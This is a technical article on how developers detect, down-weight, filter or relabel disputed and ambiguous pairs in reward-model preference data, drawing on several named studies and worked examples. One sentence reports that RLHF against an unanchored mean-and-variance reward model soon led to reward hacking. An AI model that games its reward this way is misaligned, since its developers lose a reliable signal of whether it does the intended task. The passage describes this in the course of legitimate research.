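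HelpSteer2's separate 1-to-5 scores allow a simpler design. A classifier predicts what share of raters would give a response each score, and the detector multiplies the shares for 1 and 5. If 30% would give a 1 and 30% a 5, the product is 0.09. If only 2% would give a 1 and the share for 5 stays at 30%, the product is 0.006.

### A detector slightly better than guessing

The table gives AUROC for finding pairs on which raters significantly preferred opposite responses.

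| Model | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Single-score reward models | 0.400 to 0.494 | 0.481 to 0.489 |
| Mean and variance, trained only on which response won | 0.549 | 0.573 |
| Mean and variance, trained on ties and strength as well | 0.615 | 0.582 |
| Classifier of 1-to-5 scores | – | 0.648 |

Zhang and colleagues put the share of such pairs at 11% for MultiPref and 15% for HelpSteer2. At those rates, a test set of about 500 pairs gives a 95% margin of error of roughly 0.08 for MultiPref and 0.07 for HelpSteer2, so the classifier's lead on HelpSteer2 could be due to chance. The mean-and-variance model trained on ties and preference strength also predicted which response raters preferred as well as an ordinary reward model did. The one trained only on winners did much worse, with 53% accuracy on MultiPref compared with 66%.

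A detector with an AUROC of 0.615 is a poor filter. Suppose a developer has 500 pairs, of which 11% (55 pairs) are strongly disputed, and drops the 100 that the detector ranks as most divisive. If the detector's scores are normally distributed with the same spread for disputed and other pairs, those 100 would include about 17 of the 55. Dropping 100 at random would remove about 11. The developer would lose 83 pairs that were not strongly disputed and keep 38 that were. If ambiguity plays a part in the usual fifth of disputes, only about three of the 17 would involve an ambiguous prompt.

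The same detector is more useful for deciding which pairs should get extra ratings. In a dataset of 10,000 similar pairs, the 2,000 it ranks as most suspect would contain about 350 strongly disputed ones, compared with about 220 in a random 2,000. Two more ratings per pair would cost $7,000 either way, at the $1.75 per judgement used earlier, so the detector would cut the cost per strongly disputed pair by a little over a third. Zhang and colleagues built their detectors on an 8-billion-parameter model from 2024, and a current model might do better.

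### Anchors for the variance

The variance in such a model can be hard to interpret. If the labels record only which response won, the model predicts that A wins with probability

$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution. For the football pair this is $\Phi(0.5/2)$, or 0.60. Multiplying every mean and standard deviation by ten gives $\Phi(5/20)$, which is the same, so no number of such labels can settle how large the variances are. Zhang and colleagues' cut-offs avoid this problem, because multiplying by ten would turn most ties and slight preferences into significant ones. But they work only if the labels record strength.

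Fang and colleagues fix the scale with two extra yes-or-no labels per response, which they call anchors. One records whether the response is above a low quality bar, $\tau_1$, and the other whether it is above a high one, $\tau_2$. If $z_1$ and $z_2$ are the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the chances of clearing each bar, then

$$\sigma = \frac{\tau_2 - \tau_1}{z_1 - z_2}, \qquad \mu = \tau_1 + \sigma z_1$$

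With the low bar at −1 and the high bar at 1, a response that clears the low bar 84% of the time and the high bar 16% of the time has $z_1 = 1$ and $z_2 = -1$, so its mean is 0 and its standard deviation is 1. If the figures are 69% and 31%, the mean is still 0 but the standard deviation is 2.

The experiments depart from this theory because Fang and colleagues had no human labels of this kind. They instead took scores from an existing reward model or a DeepSeek V4 judge and split them at two thresholds. One machine grade per response doesn't show how many people would place the response above the bar, so the learned variance may partly reflect how hard the machine's grade is to predict.

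Anchors improved the reward models in most comparisons. A 3-billion-parameter model trained on HelpSteer3-Preference with anchors from the smaller DeepSeek judge scored 83.8% on RewardBench, compared with 78.7% for a mean-and-variance model without anchors and 79.4% for an ordinary model trained on vote shares. On a benchmark of human preferences, the three models scored 61.4%, 60.3% and 60.9%. When they were trained on MultiPref, the gain on RewardBench was larger (80.4%, compared with 73.2% and 71.7%), but on human preferences the anchored model scored 58.2% and the ordinary one 59.3%. Some of the improvement probably comes from using a stronger model's judgements, which would help even if raters never disagreed.

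In RLHF, the mean-and-variance model without anchors soon led to reward hacking, and the anchored models did not. The variance also helped when Fang and colleagues used an anchored model to pick the best of several responses. They got better results by ranking responses on a low quantile of their score distributions, which penalises a wide spread. For an ambiguous prompt, this could favour a response that covers both readings. On the US sports app, the American response is worth 0.9 on average with a standard deviation of 0.3, and the combined one is worth 0.8 to everyone. If the scores are normally distributed, the American response is worth about 0.70 at the 25th percentile, so it ranks below the combined one.

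Fang and colleagues' main experiments measure accuracy, calibration and performance in RLHF. They don't test whether the variance identifies the pairs that raters disagreed on, so it is unknown whether anchors would improve on 0.615.

### Down-weighting with a margin

Padmakumar and colleagues leave disputed pairs in the data and try to change how much the reward model learns from them. They asked Llama 3 70B to choose between the responses in each training pair ten times, with some randomness so that its answers could vary like those of a group. The votes set a margin $m$, which is 1 if all ten agree and 0 if they split evenly:

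$$m = \frac{|v - 5|}{5}, \qquad \text{penalty} = -\ln \sigma\big(r_{\text{chosen}} - r_{\text{rejected}} - m\big)$$

$v$ is the number of votes for one of the responses. A margin of 0 leaves the ordinary penalty unchanged, while a margin of 1 means the chosen response has to be one point further ahead for the same penalty.

Predictions are meant to match how a population would vote, so score gaps on disputed pairs should be small. But the formula doesn't shrink those gaps. The table gives the gap that minimizes the average penalty when the recorded labels split in the same proportion as the synthetic votes.

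| Split | Margin | Best gap without the margin | Best gap with the margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5–5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6–4 | 0.2 | 0.41 | 0.45 |
| 8–2 | 0.6 | 1.39 | 1.81 |
| 9–1 | 0.8 | 2.20 | 2.91 |

The margin widens every gap except the one that was zero, and widens those on agreed pairs most. Disputed pairs lose influence only relative to the others.

The reported gains are modest. For the 106 test pairs whose prompt allowed several correct answers, the correlation between predictions and expected votes rose from 0.572 to 0.626, and the average error fell from 26 percentage points to 23. For prompts with one correct answer, the correlation barely changed. The correlation rose from 0.472 to 0.658 on PRISM but fell from 0.677 to 0.637 on WebGPT, and each of these figures is based on 25 pairs. The margin may not explain all of the gain, because Padmakumar and colleagues trained their own model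 and chose its learning rate from several options, but used a downloaded model as the baseline. Retraining their model without the margin would show how much of the gain the margin caused.

The synthetic votes are another weakness for ambiguous prompts, because ten answers from one model measure how consistent that model is rather than how much people disagree. If Llama always interprets "football" as the American game, the vote is 10–0 and the margin is at its maximum, so training has its strongest effect on a prompt that divides people.

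Multiplying a disputed pair's penalty by a small weight, such as 0.2, has a similar limit. It flattens the penalty curve, but the curve's lowest point for the 60/40 football prompt is still at a gap of 0.41. The weight reduces the prompt's effect on how the model scores other text, which is useful if the prompt's labels are unreliable. To get a smaller gap on the prompt itself, a developer has to change the label, for instance from a majority verdict to the share of votes.

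### Filtering with a reward model

Filtering by rater disagreement, as NVIDIA did for HelpSteer2, requires several labels per pair. Developers with one label per pair can instead score both responses with a reward model and drop the pairs in which the rejected response scores higher.

Djuhera, Ahmed and colleagues (2025), in *When Data Is the Algorithm*, tested this on five public datasets. In four of them, including HelpSteer2, the reward model's ranking conflicted with the label for 20% to 30% of pairs. They used each dataset to train an 8-billion-parameter Llama model by direct preference optimisation, with and without these disputed pairs. Removing the disputed pairs raised the average score across 14 benchmarks by 0.5 to 1.5 points for every dataset. For HelpSteer2, the average was 50.1 before any preference training, 50.4 after training on all pairs, and 51.4 after training without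 the disputed pairs.

Djuhera and colleagues next applied a stricter filter to the five pooled datasets, keeping only pairs that the reward model accepted and whose prompts a language model had rated good or excellent. The resulting 170,000 pairs gave a slightly higher average score than TuluDPO, the best single dataset (54.2 compared with 54.0), but a lower score on following instructions (79.4 compared with 80.4). They then added 17,000 pairs, mainly on maths and code, and 3,000 information-seeking and reasoning pairs whose prompts had been rated only average. The final average score was 56.0, and the score for following instructions was 81.1. The average score rose by 0.7 when they added the last 3,000 pairs.

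The prompt filter matters for ambiguous prompts because a low rating can mean that a prompt lacks context or leaves the user's intent unclear. The filter would reject 35% of HelpSteer2's prompts. On the pooled data, neither the prompt filter alone (53.3) nor the reward filter alone (51.7) matched the unfiltered TuluDPO.

Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, filtered on a much larger scale, reducing 40 million pairs to 26 million. They kept pairs whose labels agreed with reward models trained on carefully checked data and sent many of the others to LLM judges. In an earlier version of the dataset, adding 12 million unfiltered pairs did not improve the initial reward model, while adding filtered pairs improved it steadily. Swapping the winner and loser in discarded pairs and adding them back further raised the final 8-billion-parameter model's average on seven benchmarks,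 from 85.8 to 88.6.

Both studies show that public preference data contain many bad labels, but this kind of filter can make things worse on ambiguous prompts. Suppose that in 100 pairs like the football one, 60 labels favor the American response and 40 favor the soccer response. A reward model trained on these labels scores the American response higher, so the filter keeps the 60 pairs and drops the 40. The 60 remaining prompts are still ambiguous, but their labels are now unanimous. The reward gap that best fits the labels was 0.41 before filtering, and now it has no upper limit. Swapping the 40 labels instead of dropping them has the same effect, but on all 100 pairs.

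Liu and colleagues checked the filter's decisions against human judgement. People agreed with 86% of the labels it kept and 92% of those it swapped, compared with about 71% and 60% when two older reward models did the filtering. So most of the swaps probably corrected mistakes. But a checker who reads "football" as most people do would also approve a swap that erased the less common reading, so this test can't detect such errors.

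None of these experiments removed only ambiguous prompts. Djuhera and colleagues' benchmarks cover maths, code, general knowledge and similar subjects, and a program can score every answer, so they would barely detect a model getting worse at handling unclear requests. A direct test would train one model on all of MultiPref, another without the pairs that coders mark as ambiguous, and a third with the same number of pairs removed at random. All three would then answer prompts whose writers have said what they meant.

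### What a filter would remove

Zhang and colleagues chose the 50 divisive WildBench prompts by ranking prompts with their score classifier, averaging its results over responses from five leading models, and taking the top 5%. Eight of the 50 are underspecified, and 21 involve disputes over whether to comply or refuse. Removing all 50 to get rid of the unclear ones would therefore discard about five other prompts for each underspecified one. Zhang and colleagues don't report how many underspecified prompts the rest of WildBench contains, so it isn't clear that the ranking finds them better than chance.

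They recommend removing divisive prompts from benchmarks that use an LLM judge, because the judge picks a winner where people wouldn't agree on one. In all 21 disputes over refusals, the judge favoured the response that complied. This is a good reason to remove a prompt from a benchmark, but a weaker reason to remove it from training data, where the developer can still correct the label.

Filtering by the prompt's wording has the opposite problem of removing too much. Of the 3,580 queries in Malaviya and colleagues' study, dropping the 1,881 that needed context would remove 53%, while dropping only those that GPT-4o labelled ambiguous would remove under 2%. The share removed depends almost entirely on whether the filter targets missing context or competing meanings.

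Dropping prompts also changes what the language model can learn. People will keep sending short, unclear requests, and the model has to learn when to guess, when to cover several readings and when to ask. It can learn this from preference data only if the data include such prompts. Djuhera and colleagues noticed a small example in a coding dataset, where many of the lowest-rated prompts had contradictory requirements or missing information. The responses still worked because they relied on reasonable assumptions or dummy data. Filtering by prompt quality would remove these responses along with the badly written prompts.

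The case for dropping disputed pairs is strongest when a model would learn something false from their labels. Djuhera and colleagues argue that underspecified prompts push the chance of either response winning towards 50%, leaving little to learn from. Liu and colleagues saw a worse effect in early experiments, where reward models trained on a mix of pairs with opposite preferences tended to pick up irrelevant cues such as text format. Writing out the preference behind each pair first helped to avoid this. They left the finding out of their main results because they hadn't studied it enough, but it suggests that adding the missing information can prevent the same harm as dropping the pair.

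### Unclear instructions and unclear prompts

Before removing a disputed prompt, a developer should check whether the rating instructions caused the dispute. *Data Annotation as Measurement* reserves "ambiguity" for unclear instructions and uses "impossibility" for items that don't contain enough information to settle the label. A developer can address ambiguity by rewriting the instructions, and impossibility by reprocessing or filtering the items. In these terms, the PostgreSQL prompt is a case of impossibility, because no instruction can reveal what its author wanted.

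The pattern of disputes helps distinguish gaps in the rating instructions from ambiguity in a prompt. If raters split on many clear prompts over the same question, such as whether a longer answer is more helpful, the instructions probably need a rule for it. If they split over what one prompt means, the prompt is missing information.

Better instructions can make human checking more effective. In Liu and colleagues' study, human checking raised a reward model's average score by 0.4 points when annotators saw only the conversation and the two responses, by 1.1 points when they also saw notes on what a good answer to that request needed, and by 3.2 points with a full protocol that included search engines and other tools.

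An instruction can also hide the fact that a prompt lacks information. A rule that "football" always means the American game would make raters agree but still give soccer fans the wrong answer. Under a better rule, raters would mark any prompt with more than one plausible reading before choosing a response. Punishing raters for disagreeing is the worst response. *Data Annotation as Measurement* describes earlier research in which managers treated low agreement as error and refused to pay for large amounts of work, although the tasks may have been unclear.

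### What to do with a disputed pair

The steps below start with the cheapest fixes and end with dropping pairs. If the dataset has only one label per pair, the developer should first collect a few more ratings for the pairs a detector ranks as most suspect.

1. If raters split over the same question on many clear prompts, rewrite the instructions and have the pairs rated again.
2. If one response contains an error that some raters missed, point it out and repeat the rating.
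3. If the prompt's author can say what they meant, add it to the prompt and have raters judge that version. Keep the original wording for training the model to handle unclear requests.
4. If the author isn't available, use the earlier procedure for recording readings, and split the pair by reading if the winner changes.
5. If raters agree on the reading and still make different but stable choices, keep the pair and train on the share of votes.
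6. If there is no money for steps 3 and 4, down-weight the pair. Use the share of votes where there are several labels, and a smaller weight where there is only one.
7. Drop the pair if raters can't repeat their own choices under a stated reading, or if neither response is useful under any reading. Keep the prompt if real users send others like it, and generate new responses for it.

Step 4 would split the PostgreSQL pair, and step 5 would keep the refried-beans recipes in the data with their votes unchanged. Raters would learn at step 2 that neither algorithm in the number-theory pair finds a generator, and step 7 would probably remove that pair.

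Developers should store dropped pairs separately, with every rater's label and the reason for dropping them. Researchers may need them later, as Zhang and colleagues did for HelpSteer2.
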